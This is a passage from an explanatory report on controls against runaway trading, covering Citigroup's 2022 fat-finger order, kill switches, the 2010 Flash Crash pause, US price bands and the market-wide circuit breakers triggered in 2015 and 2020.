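| Cancellation by the trader at 09:10:30 | All that was still unsold | $1.4 billion already sold |

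(The regulators rounded these figures, so they do not add up exactly.)

### What the blocks, the warnings and the people achieved

A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override. Citigroup's hard blocks rejected any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They cancelled 58 of the 349 orders, worth more than half of the total value, without anyone having to understand the mistake first.

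But these blocks counted each stock separately. With a ceiling of $2 billion on each of 349 stocks, an order could in principle reach $698 billion without triggering the value limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that such a block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the error.

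Even a $4 billion limit can let large errors through, since it is 69 times the size of the trade the trader wanted. An order 50 times too large would have come to $2.9 billion, twice what Citigroup actually sold by mistake, and would have passed. Any fixed limit has this weakness because it has to allow the largest genuine trade. So Citigroup also added a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, which adjusts to how much of each stock the market can absorb. It already used that limit for orders that bypassed its algorithms.

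The warnings did not stop the order. Of the 711 messages, 65 were for hard blocks and 646 were for soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once. The most useful soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million. Its message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the value could not be found. One failed data feed had therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up.

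Automatic suspensions did much better once trading began. They halted 242 of the 284 orders that the algorithm had started to work on, mostly, it seems, because the algorithm was sending messages to the market too fast. Another control, which suspended a stock if its price had moved by 15% since the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets turbulent, and nobody had reviewed it since.

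The staff responsible for watching for such errors did not help stop the order. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

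The trader found the error almost by chance. At 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade, the trader expected to see a position that would gain $1.075 billion in value if shares doubled. Instead the screen showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing rapidly. It took several attempts to cancel the order. Measured from 08:56:40, when the orders entered the algorithm, the stop latency was 13 minutes and 50 seconds: about ten minutes to notice and three and a half to decide and act. (The PRA's notice also implies that the first trades came only at about 09:01, which would make it shorter.)

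Over those 14 minutes Citigroup sold an average of $1.7 million of shares a second, about two-thirds of the rate at which Knight built up its positions. Without the trader's cancellation, the algorithm could have gone on selling up to $24.6 billion of shares. But the cancellation came in time only because the earlier blocks had removed most of the order and the algorithm was spreading the rest over a day. A program that sent everything to the market at once would have finished long before 09:07.

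Citigroup settled in May 2024. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), a set of barristers' chambers, describes the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA had been criticising the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also found that between January 2020 and February 2021 traders changed a maximum order value in another Citigroup system 985 times without the required approval. If traders can raise a limit without approval, it works more like a warning than a hard block.

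### Kill switches at brokers and exchanges

A kill switch is for orders that get past the pre-trade controls. The trading firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, or the exchange can operate one. In a futures industry survey reported by Markets Media, every clearing broker that responded had a kill switch or another way to stop orders.

Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes the kill switch on the company's futures exchange. A trading firm or its clearing firm activates it through a website or from its own software. The exchange then rejects all new orders under the chosen identifier for futures, options or both. It cancels orders already waiting only if the firm selects that option, so a hurried user could leave them open. To start trading again before the next session, the firm has to contact the exchange's trade desk, a deliberate extra step that gives people time to find the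 fault.

Many exchanges also offer to cancel a firm's waiting orders automatically if the firm's computer loses its connection to the exchange. Otherwise, those orders could trade at outdated prices while the firm could not withdraw them. Automatic cancellation would not have helped Knight, because its faulty program stayed connected throughout. It can also cause a false stop when a healthy program briefly loses its connection.

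The European rules on firms' kill switches, in the chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also require a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order. A firm that cannot trace its orders must either stop everything or search for the source while losses grow, as Knight did.

Exchanges must also cancel a firm's unexecuted orders in some cases under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). They must do so when the firm asks because it is technically unable to cancel the orders itself, when erroneous duplicate orders are waiting on the exchange, and after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. An exchange would therefore have to cancel a firm's waiting duplicates, not just telephone the firm about them. But a program like Knight's would leave few orders to cancel, because its orders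 traded almost immediately.

### The case against cutting a firm off

*Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, a Risk.net article from October 2013, reported warnings from some people in the industry that regulators' efforts to shut down rogue algorithms could backfire.

The main danger of a kill switch is that it can leave a firm with an unhedged position. Citigroup's client trade exposed it to $1.075 billion of shares, which it planned to offset by selling. If a kill switch had cut the firm off before it sold any, every 1% fall in the market would have cost it nearly $11 million, with little it could do. A large enough loss could leave a firm unable to pay others. Cutting off a big dealer also removes a regular buyer and seller from the market, and if several dealers lost access in the same turbulent hour, prices could fall further and trigger more stops.

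Citigroup had already had a similar problem on a small scale in May 2018. One of its desks wanted to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split the purchase and resubmitted 2 million shares in time, but did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale. Citigroup therefore bought shares it did not want, pushed up the price, and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit was reasonable, but it contributed to the loss because staff resubmitted only one side of a balanced trade.

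The best reply is to make the stop narrower. If a firm can trace each order to the program that sent it, it can cut off the faulty program and keep hedging through the others. A kill switch can also let through orders that only reduce a position, and a firm can arrange in advance to hedge through another broker. For linked orders, blocking the whole basket is safer than blocking its parts separately. If Citigroup had meant to place its large order, the hard blocks on single stocks would have left it with a lopsided hedge.

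A runaway program also creates unhedged positions, and does so much faster. At its average rate, Knight would have held about $740 million of unwanted shares after five minutes. Even if prices had then moved 5% against it while it was cut off, it would have lost $37 million rather than the $460 million it eventually lost. So the objection is a good reason not to build switches that automatically disconnect a whole firm over a minor fault, but it hardly justifies leaving a program like Knight's running.

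### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The Market Access Rule is still in force, and brokers still break it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* findings for 2026 include limits that are unreasonable for a firm's business and procedures that don't ensure temporary increases are reversed, much like Citigroup's 15% threshold. Some brokers also relied on several control systems without considering what could get past all of them together.

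In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order breaching a limit. The FCA based these findings on documents, data and meetings, which are weaker evidence than sending deliberately faulty orders through a test system would be. It also found that some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, and that some compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA required two firms to give formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

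ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives the most specific guidance. It followed a review that European regulators began after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where Citigroup had sold part of its basket. The briefing is not binding, but it interprets binding rules. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory, and does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. It also strongly recommends soft blocks, and suggests that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss them, such as retyping the order's details. Such a step could have given the Citigroup trader another chance to notice the wrong box.

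The briefing also covers the kind of fault that ruined Knight. When an algorithm splits an order into smaller ones, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total of the smaller orders against the original, specifically to catch loops.

ESMA describes firms that use AI, such as reinforcement learning and generative models, to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. It expects firms to account for the full range of possible signals when they set their pre-trade limits. This is difficult because the same system may behave differently after retraining. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. The rules on algorithmic trading still apply when a person approves each order, if a computer set the price, timing or quantity. A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier must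 be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

The EU's AI Act adds little to this for now, because AI-based trading is not on its list of high-risk uses, which carry the strictest obligations for permitted systems. The EU reviews that list every year.

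## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: a five-second automatic pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Investigators found no typing error or hacker behind the fall. The trading programs involved seem to have worked as their owners intended, and much of the damage came from the way they reacted to one another. Stopping one firm's orders could end the trouble when Knight Capital or Citigroup sent orders by mistake, but in this crash there was no obvious faulty program to switch off. The five-second pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) instead stopped everyone's trading in one futures contract.

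### Programs that sped each other up

The contract was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One E-mini was worth about $54,000 that afternoon. Share prices tend to follow the E-mini's price closely because traders who expect the whole market to fall often sell the future first.

Staff of the CFTC and the SEC published their joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September, and Kirilenko and colleagues quote it at length. The Greek debt crisis had already made markets nervous when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that sold in small pieces, set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed.

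| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund's program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins to fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another |
| 2:45:28 | CME's computer pauses trading in the E-mini, 5.1% below its price at 2:32 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reaches its low, 9.16% below the previous day's close |
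| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier level, 6.4% above its low |

At first other traders absorbed the sales. Among them were 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classify as high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold few contracts at any time. Together they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not buy all 75,000 of the seller's contracts. They bought about 3,000 in the first ten minutes, and then some of them began to sell aggressively.

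In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading, yet their combined holding changed by only 200 contracts. One program bought contracts and quickly sold them to another, which did the same. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect.

These resales counted as trading volume, and the fund's program based its selling rate on volume. If 27,000 contracts changed hands among fast traders, the program's target for the following minute rose by about 2,400, although no lasting buyer had appeared. Its sales then gave the fast traders more contracts to trade among themselves. Over the 36 minutes of fall and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, which would have made the program sell nearly eight times as fast.

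Trading was heavy that afternoon, but buyers were scarce. By 2:45:28 the waiting orders to buy E-minis came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Selling a fixed share of the volume is normally a cautious method because heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers. A price floor or a limit on contracts sold per minute would have kept rising volume from driving more sales.

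Some of the missing buyers had left because their own safeguards stopped them from trading. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress that firms may program their algorithms to shut down when events no longer fit the patterns the algorithms were built for. She saw evidence that some active firms had withdrawn from the share market as prices fell, and said they may have acted properly. Stopping was the safe choice for each firm, but it also left the market with one fewer buyer.

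### What triggered the pause

CME's system, Stop Logic, is meant to prevent chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level. When many investors have placed such orders at slightly different levels, the first sale can push the price down to the next level, which triggers another sale, and so on.

According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), Stop Logic pauses trading when the latest price would trigger a series of stop-loss orders that would carry the price outside a fixed range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, a little over half a percent of the price. The system therefore works partly as a pre-action limit, because it responds to sales that have not yet happened.

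Part of the chain of selling ran before the pause took effect. In *Flash Crash Conference*, a speech he gave a year later as chief operating officer of CME's parent company, Durkin said that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. The last six points took five milliseconds, as stop-loss orders sold some 400 contracts. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for a fraction of a millisecond, and at that moment Stop Logic took effect.

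How quick this was depends on where the count begins:

| Start of the count | Time until the pause | Fall in the E-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's program starts | 13 minutes 28 seconds | 5.1% |
| The steep fall begins | About 3½ minutes | Nearly 5% |
| The final plunge begins | About half a second | About 1.2% |

Half a second is the fairest measure of Stop Logic's own latency, because CME built it to catch events like the final plunge. The same 5% fall spread evenly over an hour might never have triggered it. For preventing the crash, however, the relevant latency was at least 3½ minutes. The table also shows that the harm built up unevenly. The first ten minutes of selling caused little net change in the price, so this failure was closer to one in which harm doubles than to one in which it grows steadily.

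During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not match them, according to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry. Durkin says the market then reopened three-quarters of a point higher and rose more than 40 points over the next three minutes.

Stop Logic had already paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. CME could set a sensitive trigger because a five-second pause disrupts trading so little that a false stop would hardly have mattered.

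### The selling program ran on

Stop Logic paused the market but left every trader's program running. When trading resumed, the fund's program started selling again. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51. Its average rate rose from roughly 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause to 7,300 a minute afterwards, when the price was going up.

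CME Group, the exchange's parent company, used this to defend its customer. In its reply to the regulators' report, it said that the fund made more than half of its sales as the market rallied, and accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the steepest 3½ minutes of the fall. The program's time lag may explain why this share was below its 9% target. When volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is 4.5% of the current minute's.

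The 5% figure understates the fund's importance because the total includes all the contracts fast traders were buying from and selling to each other. Kirilenko and colleagues identified "fundamental sellers", accounts that sold substantially more than they bought over the day. In the 13 minutes before the pause, these accounts sold a net 83,599 contracts. The fund's 35,000 were about 42% of that.

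A kill switch on the fund's program at 2:42 would therefore probably have helped a lot, but someone would have had to know which program to cut off. The program's orders were small, and CME Group says that other traders could not see their total size. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. In 2015 American authorities also accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders without intending to trade, in order to move the price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and they found that large imbalances among such orders had little or no effect on later prices. The exchange could pause the market without knowing which program or trader was responsible.

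### Shares kept falling elsewhere

The pause also applied only to futures on CME's exchange. Shares continued to trade on many separate exchanges, and some kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. At their lowest, Procter & Gamble was down about 37% and 3M about 21%. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders executed more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most of these prices were far too low, but Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

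Two common kinds of order made such prices possible. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders that turned into market orders, which sell at the best price available, however low. Firms that had to display a buying price at all times, but did not want to buy, could post "stub quotes" of a cent a share, assuming no one would ever sell at that price. Once the genuine buy orders ran out, the exchanges' computers matched the market orders with the stub quotes. Schapiro thought human involvement would probably have prevented these trades.

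This affected a minority of securities. For about 86% of all securities, the day's low was less than 10% from the 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC. The worst falls were concentrated in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and whose shares trade like a company's. More than a quarter of these funds temporarily lost over half their price, though the investments they held fell far less.

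The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own brake, which slowed trading in a share if its price moved by roughly 1 to 3% within 30 seconds. Trading then switched from automatic matching to an auction run by a person, who looked for more buyers. Other exchanges did not have to wait and could keep trading the share at lower prices. Durkin argued that orders left the NYSE for exchanges with too few buyers and no comparable protection. Others told the SEC that the slowdowns attracted buyers and absorbed some of the selling. Schapiro left the question open five days after the crash. Durkin's criticism is plausible because a seller in a hurry can avoid a stop that covers only one of several connected markets. However, Durkin was speaking for a rival exchange, whose futures trade in one place and do not have this problem.

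### Why the market-wide breakers did not trigger

The United States already had circuit breakers, the only tool that could have stopped trading on all share exchanges and the related futures at once. Under the NYSE's Rule 80B, a fall of 10%, 20% or 30% in the Dow Jones index could halt trading for a period that depended on the time of day.

The Dow had closed at 10,868 the day before, so a 10% fall would have taken it to about 9,781. Its low was 9,873, some 91 points short. Durkin gave this as the reason trading did not halt, but the time of day also mattered. After 2:30 a 10% fall no longer halted trading, and the next threshold was 20%. Even if the index had fallen those 91 points, trading would have continued until it had lost another 1,087.

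The exchanges had last updated these thresholds in 1998. A 10% fall halted trading for an hour if it came before 2:00 p.m., and for half an hour if it came between 2:00 and 2:30. Only an exceptional fall justifies shutting the whole country's share market for an hour, but a five-second pause can have a trigger of half a percent. Durkin recommended lower thresholds and shorter halts, and regulators later revised the system, adding price bands for individual shares.

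### How the exchanges cancelled the extreme trades

After the market closed, the stock exchanges agreed on a common rule and cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. About 70% of the securities that had fallen at least 60% were exchange-traded funds.

Whether a trade was cancelled depended on which side of the 60% line its price fell. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, an investor whose stop-loss order sold it at $15 got the share back, but one whose order sold it at $17 lost $23 because the sale stood. The exchanges had picked the line that evening, case by case, so nobody could have known during the crash which trades would stand.

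Cancellation also hurt people who had bought. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and resold them at $38 a few minutes later. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, because $38 is close to the earlier price. Instead of making $23,000, the trader now owes 1,000 shares and loses $1,500 by buying them at perhaps $39.50. Schapiro acknowledged that people who took the risk of buying when everyone else was selling went unrewarded. This discourages people from buying during a crash, even though a crash ends only when somebody is willing to buy.

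CME cancelled no trades in its share-index futures that day. Durkin credited its automatic checks, which stopped orders from trading at absurd prices. Where a correction is unavoidable, he preferred changing the price of a trade to cancelling it. In the example, the trader would keep the shares but pay more for them, and would not suddenly owe anything. Under both methods, officials must still decide afterwards what a fair price would have been.

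Across the market as a whole, the recovery in prices reversed far more of the losses than the cancellation of trades did. Anyone who held ordinary shares from 2:30 to 3:15 lost little or nothing. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom in trades that were not cancelled, often through automatic orders they had placed to protect themselves. The buyers in those trades gained.

### Did the pause end the crash?

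The timing of the pause fits CME Group's conclusion that it led to the rally, but does not prove it. The E-mini had been falling steeply, reached its lowest price of the day at the moment of the pause, and rose once trading resumed. Stop Logic triggers only when prices are plunging and buyers are scarce, and many falls of that kind reverse by themselves, so its pauses will often come near a low point even if they have no effect. Comparing many pauses with equally steep falls that just missed the trigger would help separate the two explanations. The activations of 2008 might have been a starting point for this comparison.

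Shares are a rough comparison because they had no Stop Logic. In testimony to Congress five days after the crash, CME Group pointed out that the E-mini and the equivalent share products had moved almost in tandem until the pause, after which the E-mini stopped falling while the share market continued down. This is some evidence that the pause helped, but share prices normally follow the future with a delay, and share trading had its own troubles, including the stub quotes. Buyers were also disappearing from the share market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, waiting orders for SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level by 2:45:28.

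Kirilenko and colleagues propose that fast traders can deepen a fall in prices. When the buy orders at the best price are nearly used up, a fast trader can sell into the last of them and then offer to buy again one step lower. This does little harm in a calm market, where it speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it uses up the buy orders faster. Slower professional buyers then lose money on purchases they made a moment too early, so they demand a lower price or leave the market, and prices drop further.

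A pause interrupts this race. While the exchange isn't matching orders, selling first brings no advantage, and buy orders can accumulate without fast sellers immediately using them up. Trading then restarts with more orders on both sides. Five seconds is long enough for programs to respond and for someone already watching the screen to enter an order, but hardly long enough for anyone to work out why the market had fallen.

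Their figures for fundamental buyers and sellers fit this explanation:

| | 13 minutes before the pause | 23 minutes after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales by fundamental sellers | 83,599 contracts | 110,177 contracts |
| Net purchases by fundamental buyers | 49,665 contracts | 110,369 contracts |
| Change in price | −5.1% | +6.4% |

After the pause, the sellers sold more contracts than before, but buyers now bought almost exactly as many. The recovery therefore depended on buyers arriving, which a pause should encourage. Low prices would also have encouraged them, and one cannot tell from the figures which mattered more.

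Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the recovery. Around the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades began to reach the public data feed late, and the delay grew. A trader who sees old prices mixed with new ones can't tell what the fund is worth, and may sensibly stop buying. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, as the rules then required. This happened shortly after CME's pause, and the market recovered immediately afterwards. If the labels appeared only after trading resumed, they cannot explain why the E-mini reopened slightly higher, but they could explain part of the rally. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary and tenuous, and accept that the pause may have been needed before the data could be corrected, which would make it necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

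Arbitrage, which means buying in one market and selling in another when prices for the same thing differ, may also have broken down. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers suggestive evidence of this breakdown, which would have left the large seller dependent on the buyers in one market. According to Aldrich and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper reported large price gaps between markets both before and after the pause. If these findings are right, the pause did not immediately repair the link between futures and shares, even if it helped the E-mini.

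Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause, because researchers do not have the code of the programs that were trading and cannot recreate the decisions people made. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records and warn that other researchers are unlikely ever to validate their results. The CFTC closed academic access to the relevant data after Kirilenko and colleagues published their first findings.

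The pause very probably prevented a further plunge in the seconds after 2:45:28. Fast traders' 27,000 contracts made up about 49% of the volume in the preceding 14 seconds, so total trading ran at nearly 4,000 contracts a second. At that pace, the 1,050 contracts of waiting buy orders would have lasted about a quarter of a second unless new ones arrived, and more stop-loss orders were about to trigger. It is much less certain that the pause also produced the 6.4% recovery. Without it, buyers might have come in a minute later at a lower price, as they eventually did for most shares, which had no such pause.

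## Price bands and trading halts in the United States

CME's pause on 6 May 2010 covered futures on one exchange, while shares kept falling on many others. American regulators wanted a stop for individual shares that every exchange would have to apply simultaneously. The exchanges had a simple version running within five weeks and began to replace it with a better one in 2013. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market.

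### From halts to price bands

The first version, the five-minute halt after a 10% move in a large company's share, started on 10 June 2010 with the companies in the S&P 500 index. By June 2011 similar halts covered nearly all listed shares. Moise and Flaherty (2017), two members of the SEC's staff, point out in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that a halt could begin only after at least one trade had taken place outside the permitted range. One mistaken order could therefore stop trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it.

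The replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), checks the price before a trade happens. The SEC approved it on 31 May 2012, two months before Knight Capital's error, but the exchanges only began to apply it in April 2013. They run it jointly with FINRA. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules.

Two central data processors calculate a reference price for each share, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. They replace it only when the new average is at least 1% away, and at most once every 30 seconds. Around the reference price they set a price band, whose width depends on the type of share and on the previous day's closing price:

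| Previous closing price | Large companies and heavily traded funds (Tier 1) | All other shares and funds (Tier 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day these widths double, except for Tier 2 shares above $3.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $50. Its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. A faulty program starts selling and fills every buy order down to $47.50. The best remaining bid is $47.20, which traders can see but cannot sell to, and the program is still offering 10,000 shares at $47.50.

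The share is now in a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds, during which anyone may buy at $47.50. If buyers take all 10,000 shares, or the program's owner cancels the order, normal trading resumes. If any shares are left after 15 seconds, the main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies everywhere. It then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price.

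The band is a pre-action limit for the whole market, because it blocks a sale at $47.20 immediately, without anyone having to notice a problem. The five-minute pause is a circuit breaker that gives people time to look for news, withdraw mistaken orders and decide whether the share has become cheap.

The 15 seconds between entering a limit state and pausing trading prevent many unnecessary pauses. In 2025, shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, and only 10,763 pauses followed, about 11%. Most of the pauses were in the shares of smaller companies. The roughly 1,000 large companies in Tier 1 together had about one pause every two or three trading days.

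Since the band follows the price, it does not stop a slow fall. Suppose the $50 share loses 50 cents every minute, with its trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average lags the price by two and a half minutes, or $1.25, so the band moves down fast enough for the share to reach $40 after 20 minutes without touching the edge. At a dollar a minute, it would hit the edge within a few minutes. This leniency is reasonable when a company has terrible news, because its shares should be able to lose a fifth of their value. But it also lets a faulty program do a lot of damage if it sells slowly.

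### Price jumps that are over before anyone can react

Some price moves are far too short for a pause to help. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) describes a search of millisecond price records from 2006 to 2011 for extreme rises and falls in many American shares. The search counted only events that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, to study timescales shorter than people typically need to react. Crashes were frequent at durations below 650 milliseconds, and upward spikes were frequent below 950 milliseconds. The paper interprets this as an abrupt change from a market of people and machines to one of machines only.

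A limit state can last 23 times as long as a 650-millisecond crash, and a five-minute pause lasts about 460 times as long, so only the band can take effect during the crash. The five-minute average price hardly moves in so short a time, so the band hardly moves either and puts a floor under the price. The $50 share cannot trade below $47.50, however fast the programs are. It can still drop to $48.50 and recover within half a second without triggering a halt, and an investor whose automatic order sells at the bottom loses $1.50 a share.

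The study covers years before price bands existed, so its findings do not show how often such jumps happen now. A very brief jump does not prove that programs were reacting to one another, since one big order can use up the waiting orders just as quickly.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares such jumps in the US share market across different years. It concludes that liquidity, the supply of orders ready to trade, plays the dominant role in causing them, and that the jumps follow a common pattern. How well prices recovered varied from year to year, which the paper attributes to the mood of the market. If a shortage of orders is the main cause, the band can rule out the worst prices, but a pause is needed to bring in the missing buyers.

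### Thresholds for the whole market

The market-wide circuit breakers now depend on the S&P 500 index instead of the Dow. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of the exchanges with advisers from large trading and investment firms, describes three levels. The middle column shows where they would lie if the index had closed at 6,000 the day before:

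| Fall from the previous close | Index level in the example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | No more trading that day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. The current rules would probably have halted the market during the Flash Crash, when the Dow fell by more than 9%.

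Unlike the price bands, these thresholds do not move during the day, so a slow fall of 7% triggers a halt just as a fast one does.

### 24 August 2015: 1,278 halts in one day

The first severe test of the price bands came on a Monday morning, when worries about China's economy had already pushed markets down. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the opening of the SEC staff's research note about that day. SPY, the large fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

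Other funds fell much further. The bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, an average of more than three each.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its investments because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Traders often could not do this that morning. The New York Stock Exchange opened trading in its listed shares partly by hand, which takes longer on a turbulent day, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The rest could trade elsewhere, but without the opening auction that usually sets a price.

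Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 shares, and only 50 have opened, down 8% on average. The fund should be down 4% if the other 50 are unchanged, and 8% if they have also lost 8%. A trader who buys the fund at a 9% discount might be getting a bargain, but cannot lock in the gain by selling all the underlying shares at a known price. Many traders would sensibly wait or demand a bigger discount. The fund then falls further and hits its own band, and investors can no longer use it to judge or offset the risk of their other holdings, so each halt can make the next one more likely.

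The late openings cannot be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, even though Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' pauses to a spike in trading combined with a withdrawal of waiting orders. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were much more likely to be paused, which suggests that investors were selling them to get out of the whole market quickly. SEC staff found that waiting orders near the market price for exchange-traded products were more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes.

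The halts also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. One reason was that the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. At 9:40, with a 10% band, a large fund could fall from $50 to $45 in a single move. After 9:45, with a 5% band, it could be paused at $47.25 and again at about $49.61 as it recovered. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that lists many funds, also limited the price at which its auctions could restart trading. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC staff on how these limits could leave buying or selling interest unfilled.

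The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the New York exchange's careful manual opening, itself a safeguard, had in effect disabled it. The official S&P 500 index used prices from each share's main exchange, so it was still using Friday's close for every company that the New York exchange had not yet opened. The index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. With up-to-date prices, the shares in it had lost about 8%, enough to reach the breaker's 7% threshold.

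Since then the exchanges have changed several of these rules. If a share has no opening trade, its first reference price is now the previous day's close instead of the midpoint of the opening quotes, which could be very unrealistic. Under a further amendment, approved in January 2017, other exchanges wait for a share's main exchange to reopen it after a pause, whereas in 2015 they could resume trading by themselves after ten minutes. In February 2020 the exchanges abolished the double-width bands at the opening.

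### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

Before 2020 the market-wide breakers had triggered only once, on 27 October 1997. As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, they triggered four times between 9 and 18 March, always at the 7% level:

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
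| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions. The exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. After each halt, every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart, without the delay seen in 2015.

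CME had to stop the related futures by hand because it did not receive the share exchanges' automatic messages. Its staff were already on a conference call before the threshold was reached, and the rules required the halt, so they did not have to spot the breach themselves or decide whether to act. Stopping the futures still took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during the four delays. CME let those trades stand, while options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts. A minute is probably close to the best that people can do across two organisations, even with a rehearsed procedure and a mandatory halt.

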